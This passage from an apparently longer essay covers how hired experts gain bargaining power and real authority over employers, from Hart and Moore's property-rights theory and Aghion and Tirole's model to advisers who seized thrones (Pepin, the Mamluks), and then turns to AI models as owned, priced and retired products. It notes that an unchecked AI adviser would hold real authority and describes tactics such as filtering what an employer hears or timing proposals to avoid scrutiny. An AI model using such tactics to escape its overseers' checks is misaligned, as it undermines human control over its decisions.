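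As a sailor, the skipper is as easy to replace as any of the nine thinkers. If he owned the yacht, he would get a third of what the chef's skill produces, although he contributes nothing to it. In this example, who owns the yacht also determines whether the chef acquires the skill, so the wrong owner leaves less to share.

But ownership has a limit. Buying a firm doesn't give the new boss direct control over what its workers know, Hart and Moore write, "in the absence of slavery". The owner can lock the chemist out of the laboratory but can't keep her knowledge inside it. (An AI model is different in this respect, since a company can own it and copy it.)

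A thinker's freedom to leave protects her, but it also makes it harder for her to raise money. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore 1994) considers an entrepreneur who needs an investor's money and can't bind herself to stay. An earlier version of the paper (Hart and Moore 1991) gives a simple case. A project earns 10 a year, and its equipment would be worth nothing without her. She promises to work for two years, keeping 2 each year and paying the investor 8. At the start of the second year she threatens to leave. The investor would get nothing if she did, so they renegotiate and she keeps 5 that year instead of 2.

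An investor who expects this will lend less at the start, so some profitable projects will never get funding. The entrepreneur would be better off if she could make a binding promise. But as Bolton, Wang and Yang (2014) point out in *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management*, nobody can legally agree to enslave himself to a firm in return for its investors' money.

Employers have legal ways to keep some of the gain from a thinker's work. They can sue a former employee who takes trade secrets, and in some places they can enforce a non-compete agreement, which bars someone from working for a rival for a set period. An employment contract also usually gives the firm any patents that come out of the work, so a scientist who leaves can still make new discoveries, but the firm keeps the rights to the earlier ones.

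Hart and Moore also conclude that if an asset is useless without one particular person, it is efficient for that person to own it. Everyone who wants to use the asset already needs his agreement, so giving ownership to someone else only adds another person who has to be paid. If an asset is useful only with more than half of some skilled group, the members should control it by majority vote, which may be why lawyers and doctors so often work in partnerships. On this view, most thinkers are employees because their employers could manage without any one of them.

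That conclusion is too optimistic because it assumes that everyone can afford the assets they ought to own. Hart and Moore acknowledge that their model leaves out limits on wealth. An indispensable scientist may work for someone else only because she can't afford a laboratory or the other assets she would need. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of Firm Scope*, report a further criticism, that the theory seems to describe firms run by their owners better than large companies, whose chief executives often own little of what they control.

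### How much inventors and their colleagues receive

Three studies give an idea of the real shares, though each divides up a different total.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the total value that innovation created for society between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. His innovators are the firms that introduce new products and methods, so even the owners of capital captured very little of what their inventions were worth. Nordhaus inferred the figure from how profits and productivity moved across the economy, and it could be fairly inaccurate. But the true share would have to be more than 20 times his estimate for innovators to have kept most of the value.

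In *On the Returns to Invention within Firms* (2018), Philippe Aghion and three colleagues linked Finnish patent records to people's incomes from 1988 to 2012 and added up the income gains within firms around the time of an invention. Inventors received 8 percent of the total, entrepreneurs (the people who owned and ran the firms) over 44 percent, blue-collar workers about 26 percent, and other white-collar workers the rest. The inventors' share was this small even though Finnish law entitles employees to reasonable compensation for inventions that their employer takes over.

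The blue-collar workers' share looks surprisingly large because a firm may have hundreds of them and only two or three inventors. Each inventor may well have gained more than each machinist. The entrepreneurs had taken a risk, and part of their 44 percent made up for their lower incomes in the years before the patent application.

If the American and Finnish figures applied to the same invention, its inventors would receive 8 percent of 2.2 percent of its value to society, or roughly $2 of every $1,000. This estimate combines two countries and two methods, so it is only rough.

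It's hard to know how much of a pay rise after a patent is due to the patent, because firms that invent things may already be doing well. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) used American tax records to compare firms whose first patent application the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose application it initially rejected. Before the decision, the two groups had been growing at about the same rate.

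Most patents are worth little, so the researchers concentrated on the fifth they predicted would be most valuable. Winning one of these patents raised a firm's surplus, meaning its profits and wages together, by about $12,400 a year per employee. Average pay rose by about $3,700, or roughly 30 cents for each extra dollar of surplus.

Those 30 cents went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale. People who were at the firm in the year of the application and stayed saw their pay rise by about 61 cents for each extra dollar of surplus per worker. Excluding inventors, the figure was still 48 cents. New recruits started on the same pay as before.

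Kline and colleagues attribute this to how hard each person was to replace. They estimate that losing an experienced worker cost one of these firms about as much as a new recruit earns in a year. Experienced workers received about 73 percent of that cost as extra pay. This is close to what the laboratory example suggests. A new recruit is one of many applicants, like one of the nine thinkers, while someone who has spent five years learning the firm's methods is more like the only thinker available. However, the firms were small, with a median of 17 workers, and a company with 10,000 engineers may depend much less on any one of them.

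### The eight who left Shockley

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the invention of the transistor, opened a semiconductor laboratory in California in 1956. Beckman Instruments paid for it, and the company's founder, Arnold Beckman, left Shockley in charge. Shockley recruited some of the best young physicists and engineers in the country, but he was a suspicious and erratic manager. In 1957 a group of them asked Beckman to put someone else in charge. Beckman wavered, then kept Shockley.

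Eight of them decided to leave together, and at first they looked for an employer who would hire them as a group. One of them, Eugene Kleiner, wrote to his father's stockbrokers in New York for help. A young banker there, Arthur Rock, suggested they start their own company instead and went looking for a backer. Around thirty companies turned him down before Fairchild Camera and Instrument agreed to lend nearly $1.4 million.

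As the property-rights theory predicts, Beckman's ownership of the laboratory let him keep the building and equipment but not the eight researchers who left. California courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete agreements, so the eight could go straight into the same business a few miles away. Shockley's laboratory never became a commercial success, and Beckman sold it in 1960.

The eight still needed someone else's capital, and with only one willing backer they had little bargaining power. Each put in $500 and received a tenth or less of the new company, Fairchild Semiconductor. The parent company received an option to buy all the shares for $3 million. It exercised the option in 1959, once the business was succeeding, and each founder got about $250,000 in Fairchild stock. That was a fortune for a scientist at the time, but the option had fixed their reward in advance, and later profits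 belonged to Fairchild.

They were then employees again, and they left one by one. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore went in 1968 to found Intel. Rock raised the money quickly this time, because investors now knew what the two men could do. In the terms of the example, they now had many willing owners to choose from instead of one.

### OpenAI's staff and Microsoft

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had every right to do. Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everyone.

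The threat was credible because the employees avoided both of the problems that weaken thinkers in the laboratory example. OpenAI could have replaced almost any one of the 700, but not all of them at once. They also had a second owner to go to, Microsoft. Shockley's scientists had to search for months for a backer who could fund a laboratory, whereas Microsoft already supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models and had a licence to use its technology. A united workforce with two rival owners is in the same position as the single thinker who gets 67.

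Altman agreed to return within five days of his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the staff letter.

The employees' threat to leave may have been weaker than it appeared. Business Insider reported the following month that many of them had not wanted to work for Microsoft. Moving would also have cost them money, since investors were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Shapley's assumption that threats are easy to carry out therefore did not hold. But the board would have had to risk the whole company to find out whether the employees meant it. The planned share sale also gave employees a large financial reason to want the old management back, so the letter isn't a pure test of what their skill was worth.

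Shapley's formula divides money, but OpenAI's staff used their leverage to put their former boss back in charge of the company. Even the most prominent of them had far less effect acting alone. When Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI named a new chief scientist the same day.

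## How hired experts gain control over those who employ them

OpenAI's employees changed who ran the company by threatening to leave it. Experts more often gain control without threatening anyone, because their employer comes to rely on their judgement. The employer may keep formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision, while the expert gains real authority, which is effective control over it.

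Suppose a town council hires an engineer to look after its flood defences and leaves the inspections to her. After ten years she knows which embankments leak, which contractors cut corners and why her predecessor put a pump where he did. The councillors know none of this, and much of it exists only in her head. When she recommends rebuilding the north embankment, they can question her, but they have only her answers to go on. They can't tell whether the south embankment needs the money more, so they approve her plan. They still have formal authority, but the engineer has decided how the town spends its money.

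Nobody has lied or broken a rule, and the engineer's advice may be excellent. But the councillors would have approved the plan just as readily if she had favoured the north embankment to protect her own house.

### Weber on amateurs and officials

The sociologist Max Weber saw the same thing happening in governments. In *Economy and Society* he wrote that a political master facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this was as true of parliaments and elected presidents as of kings.

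One of his examples is Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, who issued decrees to abolish serfdom. According to Weber, the officials who were supposed to carry them out ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. (Prussian landowners also opposed the change, and Frederick needed them as army officers, so the officials' expertise was not the only obstacle.)

Officials can also protect their advantage. Weber observed that they keep far more secret than their work requires and resist parliament's attempts to investigate for itself. A poorly informed parliament suits them because it has to take their word.

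Weber concluded that an absolute monarch may have less influence over his own government than a constitutional monarch, despite looking stronger. The absolute monarch learns about his government only from his officials, while a constitutional monarch also hears from people who criticise the officials in public.

Weber expected officials to become more powerful. He remarked that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance" and thought only a bureaucracy could handle the complex administration of a mass industrial society (Beetham, *Bureaucracy*, 1997). A ruler who finds officials overbearing therefore can't simply do without them.

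But Weber denied that being needed is enough to make people powerful. If it were, he pointed out, slaves would have held power in societies where they did most of the work. He also noticed that officials will usually work for whoever is in charge. An invading army can keep a country's administration running by replacing only a few people at the top. So officials may have much control over the decisions they handle but very little over whom they serve.

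### Emerson on dependence

Weber's point about slaves leaves open why being needed seems to help the engineer but not the slave. The sociologist Emerson offered a way to explain this in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power is a feature of a relationship rather than of a person, and that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A (in his notation, Pab = Dba).

B depends on A more if B cares more about what A can provide, and less if B could easily get it elsewhere. The council depends heavily on its engineer if the town floods often and no other engineer knows the embankments. If the next town's engineer knows them just as well, the council depends on her much less, even if the town floods often.

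Emerson wrote a second equation for the council's power over the engineer, because she also depends on the council. If the council is the only employer in the region that needs her skills, each side could have a great deal of power over the other. Emerson thought that even when neither side has an advantage, each can still make the other do things it would rather not do.

This explains why the slaves in Weber's example were not powerful. Their owners needed slaves as a group but could replace any one of them, while each slave depended on his owner for food and often for his life.

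Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance one party can overcome in the other, and he did not limit it to any one subject. Someone who depends on another person for love, he wrote, might let that person draw him into crime. Similarly, councillors who fear losing their engineer might let her decide where the new school goes, although she knows nothing about schools.

He listed four changes that would make an unequal relationship more equal. For the council, they would be:

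- caring less about what the engineer provides, for example by moving houses off the flood plain;
- finding another source of it, such as a second engineer;
- giving her more reason to value the job, perhaps with a title or public honours;
- reducing her other options, for example by agreeing with nearby towns not to hire her.

People who do none of these may instead change their values so that giving way hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction. The councillors might decide that a good councillor never second-guesses an engineer. They would feel better about approving her plans, but they would depend on her just as much.

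Emerson didn't specify how the two parts of dependence combine, so his equation can't be used to calculate anyone's power. It is also hard to see how much one side depends on the other until they disagree.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of an employer who keeps the right to decide but loses control of the decision. Its central idea, taken from Weber, is that an employer can always overrule a subordinate but won't if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly similar things.

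In the model, an employer and an expert consider several projects. The projects look identical until someone studies them, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly isn't worth the risk. The employer studies them and has probability E of learning what each is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The expert has probability e of learning the same thing.

If the employer is informed, she picks her own favourite project and doesn't need the expert's advice. If neither is informed, they do nothing. If only the expert is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. The expert decides, and so has real authority, only in this last case, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the probabilities that the employer and the expert are informed.

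Suppose the employer checks carefully, so that E is 0.6, and the expert is informed half the time, so that e is 0.5. His real authority is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If she hardly checks, so that E is 0.1, and he is informed 95 percent of the time, his real authority is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

| Outcome | Employer checks carefully (E = 0.6, e = 0.5) | Employer hardly checks (E = 0.1, e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
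| Employer's favourite project | 60% | 10% |
| Expert's favourite project | 20% | 85.5% |
| No project | 20% | 4.5% |

The employer has exactly the same formal authority in both columns.

Whether the employer should mind losing control depends on how closely the expert's aims match hers. Suppose her favourite project would earn her 100 and the expert's favourite would earn her 50 on average. She can then expect 70 if she checks his proposals carefully and about 53 if she hardly checks. If his favourite would earn her 90, she can expect 78 with careful checking and 87 with hardly any. She does better by giving up control once his favourite is worth more than about 76 to her. That threshold falls if her time is valuable, because these figures don't count the time she spends checking. But an employer who can't judge the expert's proposals may also find it hard to judge how closely his aims match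 hers.

The expert puts in less effort when the employer checks more, because his work only affects the outcome if she is uninformed. In the example, finding a good project is worth more than twice as much to him when E is 0.1 as when it is 0.6. Some employers are therefore better off knowing less. LeCun's advice to give the best scientists a long leash relies on the same trade-off.

Aghion and Tirole even conclude that a firm benefits from giving its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise. If a manager with time to spare promised not to interfere, her staff wouldn't believe her, because she would still have good reason to do so. If she is overloaded, they know she doesn't have the time.

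Urgency has a similar effect. An employer who will lose sales while she investigates a proposal has a reason to approve it quickly. For the same reason, company directors who don't think about the annual report until it arrives usually have to accept it. An expert may therefore gain by submitting a plan late if the employer would dislike it, although the delay might also make the employer suspicious.

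Suppose an expert in the model could explain his work in a way that makes future checking easier for his employer. She would then be more likely to choose her own favourite project, which has some value to him, and he would be less likely to get his. If he is informed half the time, explaining benefits him when her favourite is worth more than half as much to him as his own. If he is informed 95 percent of the time, it has to be worth more than 95 percent as much. So the best-informed experts have the least to gain from teaching their employers, unless the two sides want almost exactly the same things. Real experts may still explain their work out of professional pride or because they enjoy teaching, which the model leaves out.

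An employer can give up formal authority too, by promising not to overrule the expert. Aghion and Tirole expect this mainly for decisions that matter little to the employer and a lot to the expert. Real authority over important decisions is more likely to pass to the expert without anyone intending it, because the employer has too much else to do.

The formula holds only if an uninformed employer accepts whatever the expert proposes. In the model she has good reason to, because his favourite project is never worse for her than doing nothing, but real proposals can be much worse. If she refuses everything she can't check, the expert has no real authority, however much he knows. Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which she withholds approval until he shows her evidence that rules out the harmful projects, but this works only if she can verify the evidence.

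The employer in the model can also take back any decision whenever she likes, and the expert never tries to take her position. This makes the model a good description of advisers who quietly run a department, but it can't explain how an adviser becomes king. (An AI system whose recommendations nobody checks would have real authority in this sense while still being somebody's property.)

### Evidence from factories and universities

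The best-known evidence comes from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied France's state tobacco monopoly for *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Rules covered almost everything in its factories, and the one thing managers couldn't predict was when a machine would break down. Only the technical engineer and the maintenance men could repair the machines, which gave them great power over the workers and the managers, as O'Byrne explains in a dissertation on power within organisations.

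The maintenance men also kept themselves hard to replace by working from rules of thumb and destroying written instructions for looking after the machines. Under the model, one would expect this from able experts whose aims differ from their employer's. The men had power over the factory because only they could fix its breakdowns, so preventive maintenance could have taken away much of that power by making breakdowns rarer. Even at their strongest, they did not run the monopoly or set its prices.

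A team at the University of Alberta that included Hickson turned Crozier's idea into a general theory. They proposed that a department gains power by coping with uncertainty if its work is also central to the organisation and hard for anyone else to do. A department can cope by preventing a problem, forecasting it or dealing with it when it comes. A sales department might stop orders from falling, warn the factory that they are about to fall, or find new customers after they have fallen.

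C. R. Hinings and three co-authors tested the theory in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (1974), using data on 28 departments in seven small breweries and packaging factories. They chose these firms because they all had the same few departments. Coping with uncertainty was the most important source of power. Next came how quickly production would suffer if the department stopped work, then how hard the department was to replace, and last how many other departments it dealt with. A department that deals with many others may still not be urgent to production. An accounts office may deal with everyone in a brewery, but the brewery can keep making beer for weeks without a budget, whereas it will soon have to stop if nobody orders malt.

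These results support Crozier, but the study covered only 28 departments. It also compared departments at the same level of the hierarchy, so it can't show how much control any of them had over the owners.

Later research raised doubts about whether control over important problems gives a unit power. In a study of health care units published in 1989, Lachman applied the same method twice, about two years apart. Each time, the powerful units were the ones that coped with uncertainty, were central and were hard to replace. But changes in these traits did not predict changes in power. The best predictor of a unit's power was its earlier power. O'Byrne reports that Lachman suspected control over important problems might be a sign of power rather than its source.

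One study of a university suggests that a department may become powerful because others need it and stay powerful after they no longer do. The university divided its budget according to student numbers, which favoured the departments that were already powerful. When students began choosing other subjects, the rule would have moved money to weaker departments. The university then stopped linking budgets to student numbers. According to O'Byrne, the powerful had been able to change the rules in their own favour.

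Another of O'Byrne's examples shows how an expert can win an argument by controlling what the employer hears. A company was divided over which computer equipment to buy. Someone who dealt with the staff, the suppliers and the board passed on good news about one option and bad news about the others, and the board chose the option this selection favored.

Astley and Zajac (1990) found in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange* that a department's power comes from its place in the whole flow of work, and they object to explaining that power by looking at two departments at a time, as Emerson's equation does. This matters for employers because an owner may depend on people she never deals with directly. The head of the tobacco monopoly might not have known any of the maintenance men by name, but he depended on them to keep the machines making the cigarettes he sold.

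### Machiavelli on the sole adviser

Experts who control decisions may eventually want their employer's position as well. Niccolò Machiavelli warned rulers about this in chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written in about 1513. He had worked for the republic of Florence for 14 years, partly as an adviser, until the Medici family returned to power and dismissed him. He hoped the book would persuade them to hire him again.

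Machiavelli says that a prince who isn't wise himself can't be well advised, unless he happens to leave everything to one very capable man. Such a prince might be well governed, but not for long, because the adviser would soon take the state from him.

Hiring several advisers is safer than relying on one, but it doesn't solve the problem. Machiavelli expects each adviser to think of his own interests, and a foolish prince won't know how to correct them or combine their advice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, hiring more experts doesn't make the employer informed. It can still help if the experts disagree in front of her, because she at least learns which questions to ask.

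His own advice to the prince is to choose a few wise people, ask them about everything, listen patiently, and then decide alone. They may speak freely, but only when asked. In the previous chapter he recommends giving a good minister so much honour and wealth that the minister fears any change of ruler. This is the third item on Emerson's list, giving the expert more to lose.

Machiavelli gives no example of an adviser who took a state this way, and he makes it sound easier than it usually was. Three earlier cases suggest that an adviser needed more than a weak or ignorant ruler.

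### Pepin becomes king of the Franks

The Merovingian kings ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century. Their chief servant, the mayor of the palace, began as the manager of the royal household. The mayors then took over the royal estates, appointments and finally the army. By the early eighth century a single family held the office, and the kings had little to do with governing. When the king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel did not replace him.

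His son Pepin did put a new king, Childeric III, on the throne in 743, during a period of revolts. A few years later he decided to take the title himself. According to the Frankish royal annals, he sent two churchmen to ask Pope Zacharias whether it was right that the kings of the Franks had no power. The pope answered that it was better for the man with the power to be called king. In 751 the Frankish nobles chose Pepin as king, bishops anointed him, and Childeric went to a monastery.

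The pope had reason to help Pepin because the Lombards, who ruled much of Italy, were threatening Rome, and the popes needed an ally with an army. Zacharias's successor crossed the Alps to anoint Pepin again in 754, and Pepin then fought the Lombards twice for the pope.

A century earlier, Grimoald, another mayor from the same family, had tried something similar. He sent the young heir to Ireland and put a boy who was probably his own son on the throne. Other Franks captured Grimoald and handed him to a rival king, who had him killed. Grimoald had great control over the government, but his rivals had armies. By Pepin's time, the family had defeated most of its rivals and given land to many of the nobles whose support it needed.

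Pepin's family owned huge estates and led armies, so he was hardly an ordinary hired thinker. His rise is better evidence of what can happen when an employer hands over military force and capital as well as administration.

### The Mamluks take Egypt

The Mamluks of Egypt were slave soldiers, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought many of them as boys or young men and had them trained as cavalry. He trusted them more than his relatives or his free troops, who had their own families and ambitions. The Mamluks had no land or kin in Egypt, so he expected them to be loyal only to him.

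Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusade was advancing towards Cairo. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, and his senior officers hid his death and kept issuing orders in his name. The Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders early in 1250. Al-Salih's heir, Turanshah, then arrived from Syria and began giving the best posts to his own followers. In May a group of Mamluk officers murdered him.

The Mamluks first made Shajar al-Durr ruler. About three months later she gave way to Aybak, a Mamluk commander she had married. For a time the Mamluks also put a child from al-Salih's family on the throne beside him, which made their government look more familiar. In 1261 Sultan Baybars brought a member of the old caliphs' family to Cairo and recognised him as caliph, and the new caliph formally granted Baybars the right to rule. Mamluk sultans governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

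Al-Salih had the kind of ownership over his Mamluks that Hart and Moore said a modern employer lacks, but it did not protect his heir, Turanshah. Al-Salih had armed the Mamluks and trained them together, and living together had made them loyal to each other. They also needed to act quickly, because Turanshah was about to replace them. In Emerson's terms, the new sultan depended on the Mamluks for protection, and they had just learned that they could expect little from him.

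Weber's remark about slaves holds for people who work separately and without weapons. When al-Salih bought the Mamluks, they were as legally dependent as any other slaves, although such soldiers were usually freed after training. But they were also the strongest fighting force in the country and could agree among themselves whom to obey.

### The Barmakids lose everything in a night

The Barmakids were a family of administrators from Balkh, in what is now Afghanistan. They served the Abbasid caliphs, who ruled a vast empire from Baghdad. Yahya the Barmakid had tutored the future caliph Harun al-Rashid and helped him gain the throne. When Harun became caliph in 786, he made Yahya his chief minister and gave him his seal, which let Yahya issue orders in his name. Yahya and his sons al-Fadl and Ja'far ran much of the government for the next 17 years. They supervised the finances, governed provinces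 and decided who could see the caliph.

The Barmakids fit Machiavelli's warning less well than they seem to, because the caliph Harun al-Rashid was still able to remove them. In January 803 he had Ja'far beheaded, imprisoned Yahya and al-Fadl, and seized the family's property. He appears to have met no serious resistance, and another official took over as chief minister.

Historians still disagree about Harun's motive. Some medieval writers tell of a secret marriage between Ja'far and the caliph's sister, which most modern historians doubt. Others say that Harun resented the family's wealth, or had noticed that people went to the Barmakids when they wanted something done. If this is right, the family's real authority helped cause its fall.

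The Barmakids probably knew more about running a government than Pepin or the Mamluks did. Al-Fadl had even recruited an army as governor in the east. But those soldiers served the caliph, took his pay, and did not fight for the family. People obeyed the Barmakids because their orders came with Harun's authority, so he could end their power by withdrawing it. He had also kept command of the guards who carried out the arrests.

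### What the successful ones had

Pepin and the Mamluks had armed followers who would obey them even against their ruler. The Barmakids had no such followers, and in 803 everyone expected the army to obey the caliph. In 1250, the men who killed Turanshah were among the soldiers he would have needed to protect him.

The rulers also differed. Childeric owed his throne to Pepin, and Turanshah had been in Egypt for only a few months. Harun was in his late thirties, and people had recognised him as caliph for over 16 years. He may have left most decisions to the Barmakids, but he still knew whom he could order to remove them.

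Legitimacy seems to have mattered less for taking power than for keeping it. Pepin arranged the pope's approval beforehand, while the Mamluks killed a sultan and then looked for a respectable successor. But both valued legitimacy and got it from someone who needed protection.

None of these differences concerns how much the servant knew or how many decisions he made. The steps that give an expert real authority, from delegation to the employer's inability to judge his advice, may also help him gain soldiers, money or allies. If they don't, even a badly informed employer can still dismiss him. Machiavelli's warning about relying on a sole adviser therefore applies most to a ruler who has also let him choose the commanders of the guard.

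Three cases can't prove any of this, especially since they are famous partly for how they ended. Chroniclers were more likely to write about a servant who became king or a great minister who was beheaded than about one who did his job and retired. Suppose they wrote about ten powerful ministers, three of whom took the throne, and left out 990 others who never tried. Someone who read only about the ten would think that 30 percent of powerful ministers took the throne, when the true figure is 0.3 percent.

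The winners also influenced the record. The Frankish annals that describe the pope's answer date from about forty years later, when Pepin's son Charlemagne was king. The annalists had good reason to make the last Merovingians look useless and the change of dynasty look proper, and some historians doubt that Pepin consulted the pope in 751 at all.

The famous cases can also make expert control look rarer than it was, because many servants gained control without taking the ruler's title. In Japan, the Fujiwara family married its daughters to emperors and governed as regents for the children of these marriages. The family dominated the court for most of the tenth and eleventh centuries, though no Fujiwara ever took the throne.

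## AI as a product that is owned, sold and withdrawn

A company that owns an AI model can copy it if it is loyal or restore an earlier version if it becomes disloyal, neither of which Sultan al-Salih could do with the Mamluk soldiers he owned.

The skill of an AI model lies in its weights, the stored numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. The weights are files, so their owner can run thousands of copies at once, retrain them to behave differently, go back to an earlier version or delete them. Unlike a chemist's employer, the owner of a model has residual control rights over the knowledge itself, and the model can't resign and take it to a rival. (A thief or a careless employee can still leak the files.)

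Nobody pays the model, either. No legal system lets it own money or sign a contract, so nobody who wants its work has to reach an agreement with it. In the laboratory example, the model's skill would count as part of the laboratory, and people would divide everything it added among themselves.

### What the customer gets

Most customers send requests to computers that the developer runs or rents, and never hold the model's weights. They pay by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The contract limits what they may do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids customers to use them to build competing AI systems, as AI Central's *Access Revoked* points out. The developer also shapes which requests the model will refuse through training.

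Customers can lose a model even if they keep to every term. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Requests to GPT-5 after that date will return an error. Versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples, will stop working the same day. A law firm that had spent months fine-tuning GPT-5 to write in its house style would have to start again with another model.

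Google handles some retirements differently. From 1 December 2026 it redirects requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software keeps running, but the answers may change.

Some developers publish a model's weights, making it an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable computers can then run it, and the developer can't take it back. A customer who runs one comes much closer to owning a thinker, but has to pay for the computers and the people who maintain them.

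### Falling prices and the cost of a finished task

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in March 2025 that the price of a given level of AI ability was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of about 40 a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost $2.50 in a year and about 6 cents in two. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure how long they would last.

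An AI developer can serve another customer for the cost of the computing, whereas a university takes years to train another chemist. Rivals can also build similar models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models matched the best models of any kind about three months later, on average. That estimate is based on benchmark scores, and the gap may be wider in everyday work. A developer can charge a high price only while nobody else offers the same ability, and for most abilities that hasn't been long. Much of the gain therefore goes to customers, as Nordhaus found for innovation in general.

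Token prices can mislead buyers because newer models often use far more tokens on each task, mostly to reason before they answer. If a customer can recognise a failed attempt and tries again until one succeeds, the average cost of a completed task is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. The figures below are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
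| Tokens per attempt | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Chance of success | 25% | 80% |
| Computing cost per completed task | $0.20 | $0.63 |
| Total cost if a person checks each attempt for $5 | $20.20 | $6.88 |

The newer model costs half as much per token but three times as much in computing per completed task. It is still the better buy if a person has to check every attempt, because checking then makes up nearly all of the cost and the newer model needs fewer checks.

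In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and three colleagues studied what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, which is fast but well below Epoch AI's median. Much of the progress in top scores had come from using more expensive models. The best performance of one year therefore soon becomes cheap, but the best available now may cost as much as ever. A trading firm whose competitors all use the best current models gains little from cheaper access to last year's performance.

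Customers also can't always keep the same ability at the same price when a model is shut down. A company that sends GPT-5 mini 100 million tokens a month and gets 10 million back pays $45 a month at the prices TecAdmin lists. OpenAI's recommended replacement would cost it $150, while a smaller new model would cost $15. The company's bill after the shutdown depends on whether the smaller model can do its work.

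### Laine on buying talent

The writer and researcher Rudolf Laine thinks these differences will make money more powerful. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024), he observes that rich people and institutions are surprisingly bad at turning money into talent. They struggle to recognize talent unless they are talented themselves. The best people often care more about a discipline or a mission than about pay. Someone with the drive to start a company may make a poor employee or soon leave.

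AI could remove most of this friction. Investors now compete for a star researcher once a breakthrough has made the researcher's ability obvious. If the star were an AI model, everyone who could afford the computers could have a copy. Laine concedes that it may stay hard to tell which AI is best, but buyers would no longer have to search through millions of different people with unproven abilities. An AI that can do advanced mathematics could also be set to check dull computer code all day, with no reluctance to leave mathematics. He infers that people who own capital when AI becomes able to replace human labour will keep their advantage, because everyone else will have lost the main thing they could sell.

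His argument is strongest on finding talent. Copying doesn't help the buyer check the work, and the town council would be no better at judging its flood defences if the engineer were a program. On motivation, he adds that AI will do what buyers want only within the bounds of its safety training. The developer sets those bounds and can also stop supplying the model, so the buyer has to bargain with the thinker's owner instead of the thinker.

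If every firm can rent the same top AI model, renting it gives none of them an advantage over the others. It is harder for a competitor to rent what a firm's own staff know, for instance about its customers and machines.

### Who owns recorded expertise

In their working paper *Labor as Capital* (March 2026), Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li examine what happens when employers record that knowledge and train AI on it. Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the paper in *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Crozier's maintenance men could keep their methods to themselves, but when office workers handle a difficult client or settle a negotiation, meeting assistants, chat logs and shared documents now capture how they do it.

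Under most employment contracts the employer owns these records. It may then own the model trained on them outright, or fine-tune one that stays on a developer's servers. The worker usually owns neither the records nor the model.

Cullen and her co-authors ran an experiment with 971 people from an online survey platform. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's behaviour, including their survey answers. The others saw a similar video that left this out. The researchers then offered everyone $10 for their past survey data. Of those told about AI training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. Those told about it were also less willing to take part in future surveys at the usual pay.

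The gap is too large to be chance, but selling survey answers is very different from hiding what you know from your boss. Some participants may have disliked the idea of AI training without thinking about their bargaining power. The experiment shows that people become more protective of their data when they learn about its use in AI training, and the researchers explain why with an economic model. In the model, workers share less of their knowledge now if they expect an AI trained on it to weaken their position later. This protects each worker but makes the firm less productive and its AI worse.

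Workers in the survey said they would prefer to own their data individually, but the researchers argue that this would protect them badly. Suppose ten analysts know much the same things, and each will lose $20,000 if the firm trains a model to do their work. The firm needs only one analyst's records. One analyst might sell hers for $25,000, which would leave her $5,000 better off and cost her nine colleagues $180,000 in total. An analyst who expects a colleague to sell anyway would accept far less, since she will lose the $20,000 whatever she does. If all ten had to agree, they would want at least $200,000. Cullen and her co-authors therefore favour collective bargaining over work data, for much the same reason that the nine interchangeable thinkers did better as a union.

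### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. In August 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought it for $60 billion. SpaceX had already absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

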